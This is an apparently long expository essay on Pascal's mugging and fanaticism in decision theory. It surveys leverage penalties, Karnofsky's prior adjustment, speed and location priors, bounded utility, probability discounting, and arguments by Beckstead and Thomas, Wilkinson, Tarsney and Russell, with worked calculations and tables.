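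De Blanc's theorems don't rule this out, since they assume that the prior has a computable lower bound. Justifying the extra penalty is harder. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Steven Kaas (2013) objects that we can't choose a probability on the grounds that it leads to sensible decisions. It has to come from a model of the world. If an agent lowers a probability only to avoid paying a mugger, its preferences are deciding what it believes.

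### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalising a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it would let the agent affect, because few people can decide the fates of many others. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) develops the idea and calls it a leverage penalty.

Suppose a world contains M people and only one person decides each person's fate. Anyone who decides N fates leaves N fewer for everyone else, so at most M/N people can each decide N fates. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 1/N chance of being one of them. In a world of a million people, for example, at most ten can each decide the fates of 100,000. Yudkowsky instead allows ten people to share responsibility for an event and ten events to settle each person's fate, which raises the limit on that chance to 100/N.

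If the agent regards itself as a random member of the population, the probability that it can save N people falls as fast as N rises, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If that probability is 1/N, his offer would save about one person in expectation.

But paying five dollars to save one expected life is still worthwhile. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the victim haggles and gets the mugger to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller number is 500 times as probable, so the expected number of lives is again one, and the victim pays. A worse problem is that there are infinitely many possible numbers of people to save. If each adds about one expected life, the sum diverges.

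Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. He says that expected utility "should converge" under the combination but doesn't prove it. The proof is short. Suppose that a hypothesis takes n bits to state and lets the agent affect N people, each by at most u units of utility. Its probability is at most 2^−n × 100/N and its stake is at most Nu, so the most it can contribute to expected utility is

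2^−n × (100/N) × Nu = 100u × 2^−n.

N no longer appears, and the weights 2^−n add up to at most 1 under the Solomonoff prior. The absolute values of the contributions therefore add up to at most 100u, so the sum converges absolutely. It still converges after updating, which multiplies each weight by at most 1 and then divides them all by the same number, the probability of the evidence.

De Blanc's theorems don't apply to the combined prior because it has no computable lower bound, since no procedure can work out, for every program, how many people it creates. Utility can therefore stay unbounded, and every computable environment with finitely many people can keep a positive probability. If N is infinite, though, 1/N is zero. Yudkowsky responds that if the trouble arises only with infinity, the problem may lie with infinity itself.

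### Evidence that can't persuade

With a prior this small, no evidence could be strong enough to convince the agent. In the story that gives *Pascal's Muggle* its title, a mugger in the street offers to save a googolplex of lives (10^(10^100)) for five dollars. The victim applies the leverage penalty and refuses. When the mugger then tears open the sky, reveals himself at a control panel and asks again, the victim still refuses.

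Yudkowsky estimates, very generously, that the evidence a person could receive in a century has a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10^26) to 1. Multiplying a prior probability of 1 in a googolplex by that ratio leaves it practically unchanged. The victim can come to believe that the man has extraordinary powers, but not that he will use them to save a googolplex of people.

A few days later, the victim, who is a physicist, sees a colleague's new theory of dark energy. The equations are simple and fit all the data, but he rejects the theory because it implies that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would let everyone now alive affect that many lives.

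His stubbornness about the sky is partly defensible. In a world with a googolplex of people, many would hallucinate a torn sky by chance, and they would vastly outnumber anyone who really had such power, so somebody who seems to be in that position is almost certainly mistaken. It is harder to defend rejecting a well-confirmed physical theory because of what our descendants might do with it.

The penalty causes no such trouble at smaller scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach might one day hold around 10^80 centuries of life, and that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived may decide whether they do. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10^−68. Overcoming so low a prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around a room, since the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

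### Paying without believing

An agent can also act on a claim that it can't believe. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The probability that he will save N people then rises from 1/N to about a billion in N. Multiplying by N gives about a billion expected lives, so the agent hands over the money while remaining practically certain that he is lying. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on N. Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than ignoring the sky, but "a bit suspicious".

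The billion is too high once we include the complexity penalty and the rival explanations. Suppose a mugger who can tear the sky takes 100 bits to describe if he keeps his promise and 103 bits if he saves nobody. The leverage penalty divides the honest mugger's probability by N, the number of people he promises to save, so the odds that he is honest rather than dishonest are 8/N to 1. The sky would tear in either case, so seeing it happen doesn't change these odds. The agent can then expect to save at most about eight people, however spectacular the display. Saving eight people is still worth five dollars, but only evidence about the mugger's honesty could raise the figure.

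Yudkowsky would rather refuse at first and then, if the sky opened, reconsider whether his prior had been sensible. The mugger in his dialogue has a good reply. Suppose seeing the sky open would bring the agent to even odds that the mugger is honest, and that this sight is at most L times as likely if he is honest as if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, the agent's odds must have been at least 1 to L beforehand. The unsupported offer to save N people was therefore already worth at least about N/L expected lives, which is astronomically large if N is a googolplex and L is 10^(10^26).

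So a coherent agent that values lives in proportion to their number can't both reject every unsupported offer and stay open to evidence for all of them, unless opposed hypotheses happen to cancel the offers. This applies to any prior, whatever its justification.

Yudkowsky accepts that his own reaction is incoherent and attributes it to limited computing power. A mathematician may raise the probability of a theorem from 50 to 91 per cent after seeing a helpful lemma, although the lemma always followed from the same axioms. Similarly, someone who gave a claim a probability of 10^−100 and then sees evidence of 10^10 to 1 for it should suspect the original figure was a mistake. Such revisions are sensible for people, but an ideal agent has no unfinished reasoning to correct. Yudkowsky describes the proposal as formally underspecified.

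### What the leverage penalty counts

A reward can be vast without affecting many people. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so a penalty on the number of people affected doesn't reduce the offer's value. Yudkowsky also describes a version of this penalty that counts events in a network of causes and effects. A life of N days contains at least N events, so the probability that Pascal's decision on one day determines all the others would be about 1/N, and the offer would lose its appeal.

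Some utility functions can reach huge values in relatively few steps. Suppose an agent's utility is the number written on a sheet of paper. Writing a number with k digits takes roughly k steps, so the penalty divides the hypothesis's weight by about k, while the utility is around 10^k. Many values of k have short descriptions, so the expected utility diverges again.

We could close this gap by penalising hypotheses for the utility they involve, whatever its source, but the prior would then depend on the agent's values and so would no longer describe the world. Two physicists with the same evidence would have to disagree about a theory of dark energy if one cared about happy people and the other about numbers on paper.

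Hanson's counting argument is the best reason for a leverage penalty because it doesn't rely on the decisions we want to reach. But it assumes that an agent should reason as if it were a random member of the population, which is a disputed view about how to use evidence of one's own place in the world. Kaas points out that an agent unsure of this view is vulnerable to the mugging again. If it gives a 1 per cent probability to a view without the penalty, the mugger's offer keeps at least 1 per cent of its unpenalised value, and he can make up the difference by promising a hundred times as much.

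Even if the argument is right, it doesn't solve the problem of heaven/hell hypotheses with bounded stakes. The apple god rewards only the person who gives up apples, and eating apples also affects only that person, so the penalty doesn't change the odds.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He still wants to maximise expected value, but treats any estimate of an act's value as a noisy measurement that the agent must combine with a prior.

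His simplest example is a website that ranks beers. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. The fewer real reviews a beer has, the closer its score stays to the average.

To apply this to Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky assumes that the values of our acts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then claims that an act is worth X. The estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error has a standard deviation of X. For normal distributions, the adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The prior has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², which gives

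(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²).

A claim of 1 is therefore worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. The more the mugger promises, the less reason there is to pay him. Karnofsky finds this intuitive, since a threat to harm one person is more plausible than a threat to harm a hundred. He contrasts it with assigning a 99.99 per cent chance that the mugger is completely wrong. That seems cautious, but it leaves an expected value of 0.0001X, so a large enough X still justifies paying.

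### Thin tails and heavy tails

The result depends on how quickly the prior's tails shrink, meaning how fast the probability falls as values get more extreme. We can keep the same rough estimate but replace the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, which is also a symmetric hump centred on 0. Under the Cauchy prior, the chance of a value above v falls only about as fast as 1/v. The table's last column uses a symmetric prior with even heavier tails, in which the chance of a value further than v from zero is 1/√(1 + v).

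| Claimed value, X | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior | Adjusted value, heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 22 |

All three priors give similar adjusted values when the claimed value, X, is 1. When X is large, the adjusted value shrinks towards zero under the normal prior and levels off at about 0.95 under the Cauchy prior. Under the heavier-tailed prior, it grows roughly with the square root of X, so an agent with that prior will pay any mugger who promises enough.

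Almost all the scepticism comes from the normal prior, which makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10^22 times less likely than one at the mean. The Cauchy prior makes it only about a hundred times less likely. The estimate itself contributes little to the difference, since Kaas calculates that such a rough estimate favours a true value of X over a true value of 0 by a factor of only about 1.65.

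More generally, suppose the chance of a value above v falls as v^−α. For α below 2, the adjusted value of a very large claim X varies roughly as X^(1−α), so it shrinks as X grows if α is above 1 and grows with X if α is below 1. Karnofsky reached the same threshold in a comment that Kaas quotes. He thought the crucial question was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and he expected any prior that failed this test to have strange implications.

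The Solomonoff prior fails it, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. An agent can't keep that prior over hypotheses and also assign a normal distribution to the values of its acts, because the prior already determines how probable each value is.

Log-normal priors, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, are a more realistic choice for charities. GiveWell says that the same analysis applies to the logarithms, but the result for large claims depends on how we describe the error. If the natural logarithms of the prior and of the estimate's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value of a claim of X is about 1.28√X, so a claim of a million becomes about 1,280. This greatly reduces large claims, but a larger claim still has a larger adjusted value.

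The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agreed that we should adjust estimates towards a prior but denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for Pascal's mugger. Karnofsky thought such a prior was more reasonable there than Ord did, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it. That may be true for charities whose effects differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but when a mugger can name 3↑↑↑3, the result depends entirely on the tail of the prior.

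### What life experience can tell us about the tail

Karnofsky bases his prior on life experience. We have all seen the results of many of our acts, and very few were extraordinary. Because this is evidence about the world, his adjustment is more plausibly a genuine belief than a penalty designed only to stop muggings would be.

But experience provides little evidence about extreme values. Someone who has observed a million acts, none of which saved more than a thousand lives, has good evidence that acts saving more than a thousand are rarer than about one in a few hundred thousand. The observations can't show that they are rarer than one in 3↑↑↑3, a figure that comes from the shape of the bell curve the person chose. Kaas adds that the sample is biased towards small effects that we can trace within a lifetime. Seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere may justify expecting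 the first one in the southern hemisphere to be white, but not at odds of a million to one.

Some evidence also counts against thin-tailed priors. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, notes that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is more than four standard deviations above the median is only one in tens of thousands, and the chance that it is more than seven above is one in hundreds of billions. Shulman also argues that if humanity could survive and flourish for millions of years, some ways of preventing catastrophes would be enormously valuable per dollar. The normal prior implies that no charity is that good, which leads to the absurd conclusion that humanity must be doomed.

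Karnofsky replied that all models are simplifications and that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. But a model can be useful for comparing restaurants or charities and still be wrong about events far outside its data. Kaas gives an example in which the adjustment works well. Before any research, an invention has a 49.99 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 50 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01 per cent chance of being worth 100. An analyst who is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random reports that it is worth 100. The report quadruples the odds that the invention is worth 100, but the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54.

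If we raise the top prize from 100 to a million and keep its probability at 0.01 per cent, the expected value after the report is about 400. The adjustment protects the agent only if the prior already gives larger prizes proportionally lower probabilities.

Karnofsky's approach does not justify dismissing the apple god. A thin-tailed prior based on the rewards people get for their diets would make an eternal reward for avoiding apples practically impossible. But all those rewards came before death and the god's would come afterwards, so the experience that supports the prior has no bearing on the hypothesis. The approach also works by correcting an estimate, and in the dogmatic prior the fear of hell is part of the prior itself, so there is no separate estimate to correct.

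### Charging for computing time

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002. In a simple version, a program of n bits that runs for t steps has a weight proportional to 2^(−n)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit. If a program simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 people and spends at least one step on each, its weight is less than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

Expected utility then converges if no step of the computation can add more than a fixed amount, u, to total utility. A program that runs for t steps has a stake of at most ut. The t cancels, so each program contributes at most u × 2^−n before we rescale the weights. Running times can't be computed in general, so this prior has no computable lower bound either. Like the leverage penalty, the method fails for an agent that values numbers written on paper.

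Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior for a reason unrelated to mugging. If some process computes our world, its resources may be limited, and it would then be more likely to compute worlds that need less computation. This is a substantive claim about the world, and our observations don't obviously support it. Suppose that a program that simulates distant galaxies in full runs a trillion times longer than one that simulates only our own galaxy and generates an image of the others. A trillion is about 2^40, so the speed prior favours the second program if it needs fewer than 40 extra bits of code. Simulating a photon after it has left the observable universe also takes computing time, so the prior favours the hypothesis that the photon vanishes.

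The speed prior can even strengthen a hell hypothesis. A program that simulates a rich world must keep simulating it for the agent's whole life, whereas one that sends the agent to hell can stop simulating and print a reward of 0 at every step. Suppose the agent faces its choice after a thousandth of its life, and printing zeros takes almost no time. The hell program then needs only about a thousandth of the computation. If the prior penalises the time taken to compute the whole life, this gives the hell program an advantage of about 10 bits, which raises the odds of a 20-bit clause about hell from about one in a million to about one in a thousand.

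### Charging for location

Another approach is to give a hypothesis a lower prior probability the more information it needs to specify where in the world the agent is. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), in the late 1990s, though he has since rejected it. On the usual account, one part of a program simulates a world and another part picks out one observer's experiences. The agent's probability of being that observer falls with the total length of the two parts.

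In a world with N observers, most of them need an address of at least about log₂ N bits. With 1,024 observers, a typical address takes about 10 bits, which reduces the weight by a factor of about 1,000. This reduction works much like a leverage penalty, but it comes from the same preference for short descriptions behind the Solomonoff prior. An agent that accepts that prior over its own experiences doesn't need a separate argument about random members of a population.

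Unfortunately, some observers have very short addresses, and the people with the most influence may be among them. "The first person ever born" is a short description even if a googolplex of people come later. If the first person decides whether all the others will exist, the agent's probability of being that person is still far higher than 1 in a googolplex. Only a limited number of people can have short addresses, but that doesn't limit how much those people can affect.

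UDASSA applies the Solomonoff prior to an agent's experiences. De Blanc's proof shows that expected utility still diverges if the agent's utility is an unbounded computable function of those experiences.

Location charges have an advantage in infinite worlds, because we cannot spread probability evenly over infinitely many observers but can give them steadily shrinking weights. However, people with identical experiences then get different probabilities. Suppose an experimenter wakes two identical people in rooms 1 and 2, and the chosen language gives room 1 three times the weight of room 2. Each person will accept a bet that wins $1 in room 1 and loses $2 in room 2, because its expected value is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 25 cents. Together they lose a dollar every time. Those odds seem hard to justify by any evidence about the rooms, since a language that numbered the rooms the other way round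 would reverse the odds.

A related proposal applies the penalty to value instead of probability. It weights each person's welfare by 2^−k, where k is the number of bits needed to locate that person, so the weights of all the people in a world add up to at most 1. A googolplex of people then matter no more in total than one person who takes zero bits to locate. Kaas notes that this is a special case of a bounded utility function, so it changes what the agent wants without changing its beliefs.

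Neither version changes the odds that the apple god exists. The agent has the same address in the world with the god as in the otherwise identical world without it, so the location penalty cancels. An agent that started with the dogmatic prior is still almost certain of hell.

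## Can a different decision rule remove the problem, and at what cost?

An agent can keep its prior but change its decision rule. It could cap utility, ignore small probabilities, or stop ranking every pair of acts by expected utility. Each of these rules can make an agent refuse a mugger, but each has odd consequences in other cases. Some philosophers find these consequences so bad that they would rather accept fanaticism, the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently vast good.

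### A ceiling on utility

Suppose N extra happy days are worth N/(N + 1,000) units of utility to Bostrom's Pascal. One day is worth about 0.001, a thousand days are worth 0.5, and no number of days is worth as much as 1. If he thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, the offer adds less than one 10-quadrillionth of a unit to his expected utility, so he keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises. Bounded utility also limits how bad an outcome can be.

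*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes what such an agent gives up. In its example, a fair coin decides between a long happy life and a short period of misery, and the agent can choose the terms.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

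If 10^10 years brings the agent very close to the ceiling on utility, increasing that to 10^80 years can add less utility than one second of misery removes, so the agent chooses A. A defender of the ceiling can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about 10^80 years, and Beckstead and Thomas concede that intuition may fail for payoffs too large to comprehend. A floor on utility is harder to defend, because it implies that further years of suffering eventually hardly matter.

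A ceiling on utility can even give an improbable hypothesis control of a choice. Suppose the historians of a utopia are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. An agent must choose between an action that helps everyone alive if the official history is true and one that helps a few people if the conspiracy is real. If the history is true, the world is so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds only 10^−12 to its utility. If the conspiracy is real, helping a few people adds 10^−5, which is worth 10^−11 in expectation. The agent therefore chooses the second action, because its expected utility is ten times as high.

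### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. The agent sets every probability below some threshold to zero and then maximises expected utility. It keeps its beliefs and changes only the probabilities it uses to decide. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal can ignore the mugger's promise if he thinks it is less likely than that to be kept.

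The rule's result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose an operation carries a one in a thousand risk of death, which is well above the threshold. We can divide the time in which the patient might die into a million equally likely moments. Death at any given moment then has a probability of one in a billion, so the rule sets all these probabilities to zero and the agent treats the operation as perfectly safe.

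The problem is worse when outcomes are continuous. If someone will receive a number of happy years drawn at random between 0 and 1, every exact number has a probability of zero, so an agent following the rule ignores them all. A broad prior also already splits its probability among many hypotheses. Under the Solomonoff prior, a program of 20 bits or more has a weight below one in a million, so an agent that applied the threshold to each program would ignore almost every hypothesis from the start, including any adequate theory of physics.

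Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying the threshold to the extremes of a prospect instead of to single outcomes. Their version, tail discounting, sets aside a payoff if either the chance of doing at least that well or the chance of doing at least that badly is below the threshold. The agent compares the expected values of what remains and uses the extremes only to break ties. The agent now takes the operation's risk into account, because the chance of dying is one in a thousand however we divide up the moments.

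Tail discounting still has a sharp cutoff. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also favours some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no ceiling, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is better than any given sure good. Making the threshold vague might make the cutoff less sharp, but the agent would still accept gambles with probabilities slightly above the threshold.

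Nicholas Smith defends a threshold by arguing that people with limited time can't calculate exact probabilities, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must allow a margin of error, ε. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that the new rule would need its own margin, which would let people ignore outcomes with probabilities up to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes. Smith also seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the gamble and can be lower than the probability of the least likely outcome, which wouldn't rule out fanaticism.

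Monton's own argument is that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one in a trillion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life, but replies that in moral choices countless people are gambling, and if they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. This reply works for independent gambles such as lottery tickets. It is weak for strange hypotheses, because if the apple god doesn't exist, a billion people who give up apples will all do so for nothing.

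### The devil's trades

Both solutions face a more general difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below 1 in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

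Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has a strange implication in this story. A reckless theory recommends the whole series of trades. It implies that an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any sure finite good, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory implies that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before it, but does not rank the last above the first.

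Every theory must be timid, reckless or intransitive. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of slight falls can take us from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket, which offers a tiny chance of an enormous prize, is better than the first, which offers a smaller prize for certain, so the theory is reckless.

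Ordinary risk aversion doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the utility of N years is the square root of N, so each extra year adds less utility. A one-in-a-million chance of N years is still better than 100 years for certain once N exceeds 10^14. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory replaces each probability with a weight that reflects the agent's attitude to risk, but a large enough utility can make up for any weight above zero. The agent will stop accepting such gambles only if the rule caps utility or gives some possibilities no weight.

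A second example makes timidity harder to accept. A raffle has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can alter it so that a win usually saves 10,000, but in one per cent of wins the machinery fails and saves only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. We can then raise the usual result to 100,000 lives and lower the result of a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a win usually saves 10^1003 lives, a failure saves nobody, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099. An agent that thinks no number of lives can make up for that fall must reject at least one of the changes, although each multiplies the usual result by ten and saves only one fewer life in an unlikely failure.

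Recklessness has serious drawbacks too. A reckless agent prefers a half chance of some prize x₁ to a sure prize x₀, a quarter chance of some x₂ to a sure x₁, an eighth chance of some x₃ to a sure x₂, and so on. We can combine all these chances in one gamble, a generalised version of the St Petersburg game. The agent will prefer this gamble to every prize it could yield. If the agent owned two tickets for this gamble, they would be equally good before it scratched either. But after scratching one, it would swap whatever it had won for another unscratched ticket.

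A reckless agent also becomes obsessed with infinite rewards. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. The hyperreal method in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) has this consequence.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent who is undecided between these theories, and handles that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, must itself be reckless if it gives recklessness any credence. The tiny chance that vast stakes matter then has the same effect as the tiny chance that they exist.

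### Dyson's Wager

The usual case for fanaticism is that expected value theory implies it. Wilkinson tries to defend it using weaker premises. In his main example, Dyson's Wager, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will certainly use it to save a life with bednets. The second researches how to build computers out of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could support infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that your donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10^100.

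Most people would buy the bednets. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in a hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a one per cent risk of catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust our neglect of one per cent risks, but a weaker reason to accept a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, since someone who weighs a one per cent risk correctly may still want to refuse that gamble.

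His next argument concerns an agent that would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take any gamble with a one in a million chance of success, but would take such a gamble over saving one life for certain if the prize were large enough. If we multiply every number of lives in the second choice by 1,000, the agent refuses the gamble, although the two choices have the same structure. To avoid this, it could refuse such gambles even when the sure good is trivial. But then, as with tail discounting, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

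Wilkinson accepts that a thousandth apple can be worth less than the first, but denies that moral value can diminish in this way. He assumes that each good life adds the same amount of value however many there already are. His argument is therefore stronger for an agent that values lives impartially than for Bostrom's Pascal, who might reasonably care less about his trillionth happy day than about tomorrow.

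### Ancient Egypt

Philosophers have long objected to some theories of population because they make present choices depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson uses this Egyptology objection against opponents of fanaticism. Bounded utility gives the simplest example. Suppose a world with N good lives has a utility of N/(N + 1,000), and we can either create 100 lives for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of creating 50,000.

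| Good lives in ancient Egypt | Gain in expected utility from 100 sure lives | Gain from a 1 per cent chance of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.0098 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000098 | 0.000033 |

The sure option is about nine times as good as the gamble if ancient Egypt contained no good lives, but the gamble is more than three times as good if it contained 100,000 good lives. We would therefore have to study ancient Egypt before choosing, even though nothing we do now can affect it.

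An opponent of fanaticism can avoid this by accepting Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes which act is better. Tail discounting with unbounded value satisfies it. But the principle doesn't settle what the agent should do when it is uncertain how much value Egypt contained.

### When background uncertainty settles the choice

One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. On almost every decision theory, the dominant prospect is better. But dominance usually doesn't settle whether to take a long shot. If one option saves one life for certain and another has a 2 per cent chance of saving 1,000, neither dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to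 save at least 1,000.

Tarsney showed in *Exceeding Expectations* that this can change when the agent is already uncertain about a large amount of value that it can't affect. Suppose this background value follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with a 50% chance of being within 100 units of zero. The table compares total value, including the background, counting each life as one unit.

| Total value of at least | Chance with one sure life | Chance with a 2 per cent gamble on 1,000 lives |
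|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 96.83 per cent | 96.86 per cent |
| −100 | 75.2 per cent | 75.4 per cent |
| 0 | 50.3 per cent | 50.9 per cent |
| 100 | 25.2 per cent | 26.4 per cent |
| 1,000 | 3.2 per cent | 4.1 per cent |

The gamble gives the total a better chance of passing every level, including those between the rows, so it dominates. One sure life rarely lifts the total past any given level because the background is so spread out, whereas a prize of 1,000 lifts it past many more levels.

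Wilkinson gives a general condition that depends on the scale of the background, meaning the distance from its centre within which half of the probability lies. If the sure good is worth v and the gamble succeeds with probability ε, a scale of at least v/ε makes the gamble mandatory once the prize is large enough.

If the scale is much smaller than v/ε, no prize is large enough to make the gamble stochastically dominant. In the table, the sure life raises the chance of a total of at least 0 by about 0.3 percentage points. A gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of success can't raise it by more than 0.01 percentage points, however large the prize. If stochastic dominance is the only rule, the agent may choose either option.

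As Wilkinson reports, Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to settle many choices. This uncertainty makes some gambles required at probabilities of one in a billion, and probably at much lower ones.

The condition also applies to muggings. Bostrom's Pascal has a wallet worth one happy day and sees a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. If the scale of Pascal's background uncertainty were 10 quadrillion happy days, he would have to pay for a large enough promise. That scale is only about 43 times the total number of days in eight billion 80-year lives. If Pascal values everyone's happy days equally, he may well be that uncertain about the rest of the universe. If the mugger's chance were 1 in 10^3010, paying would stay optional unless Pascal's uncertainty were almost unimaginably greater. If he cares only about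 his own days, his background uncertainty is probably too small to oblige him to pay in either case.

### The Indus Valley

Wilkinson builds his strongest objection on this result. Archaeologists know less about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley than about ancient Egypt. Suppose an agent rejects fanaticism and accepts Background Independence, and its uncertainty about how well the Indus Valley's people lived has the shape that makes a gamble dominate a sure good. Given those two commitments, the agent would not rank the gamble above the sure good if it knew exactly how well those people had lived.

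The agent knows that if it spent years on research and found the exact figure, it would conclude that the gamble is no better than the sure good, whatever the figure was. Yet until it does the research, stochastic dominance requires it to judge the gamble better. Wilkinson regards this as more absurd than fanaticism.

The Indology objection doesn't apply to every opponent of fanaticism. An agent with bounded utility rejects Background Independence, so its research might change its ranking, and it faces only the problem about Egypt. Tail discounting with unbounded value satisfies both Background Independence and stochastic dominance, so the objection applies to it. The objection also requires a background that allows arbitrarily bad outcomes. If the total had a known minimum, the sure good would raise that minimum and the gamble would not, so the gamble could never dominate.

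### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics have the same trouble with research. The Indology objection appeals to a principle he calls Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if one prospect would not be better than another whatever answer we learned to some question, then it is not better now.

Fanaticism allows gambles that are better than each of their possible results. If X and Y are independent gambles of this kind, and every prize in Y is slightly larger than its counterpart in X, then Y stochastically dominates X, so Y is better. But whatever Y's result, it is a finite prize, and once the agent learns it, the unplayed X is better. The agent therefore has to prefer Y now, knowing that it will stop preferring Y whatever it learns. Negative Reflection forbids this, so together with stochastic dominance it implies that fanaticism is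 false.

A similar reply applies to a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas. They compare a high chance of creating many lives in our galaxy with a tiny chance of creating a few. The first is clearly better. But suppose a few lives will also appear in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. Counting total lives, the choice is now between a vast number and a slightly higher probability of a small number. A timid theory may then deny that the first option is better, although nothing we do affects the distant galaxy.

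Separability is the general principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes their order. Russell adapts a result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when the number of happy lives is all that matters. Let W be a game that creates 2, 4, 8, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. An extra coin toss determines the outcomes of two more games, X and Y. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

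Taken alone, X and Y each create 1, 3, 7, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, always one fewer than W creates with the same probability. W is therefore better than either. By Separability, W here with a copy of W in a distant galaxy is better than X here with Y there. But the two pairs create the same total number of lives in every case. For example, if W creates 4 lives, X and Y create 1 and 7, and both pairs total 8. The same total would therefore have to be better than itself.

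Fanatics can restrict Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle no longer conflicts with stochastic dominance, and it still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts that the restriction is well motivated, because the idea behind Separability, that distant events are irrelevant, has nothing to do with how many outcomes there are.

He also derives a form of fanaticism from Background Independence, stochastic dominance, a finite relative of Reflection and some further assumptions. He illustrates this with an agent that gives n happy lives a utility of −2^−n. This function satisfies Background Independence and never rises above zero. But it has no floor if we extend it to unhappy lives by letting n be negative. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, and twenty have about −1 million. The agent ignores tiny chances of paradise but will accept a sure disaster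 to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently worse one.

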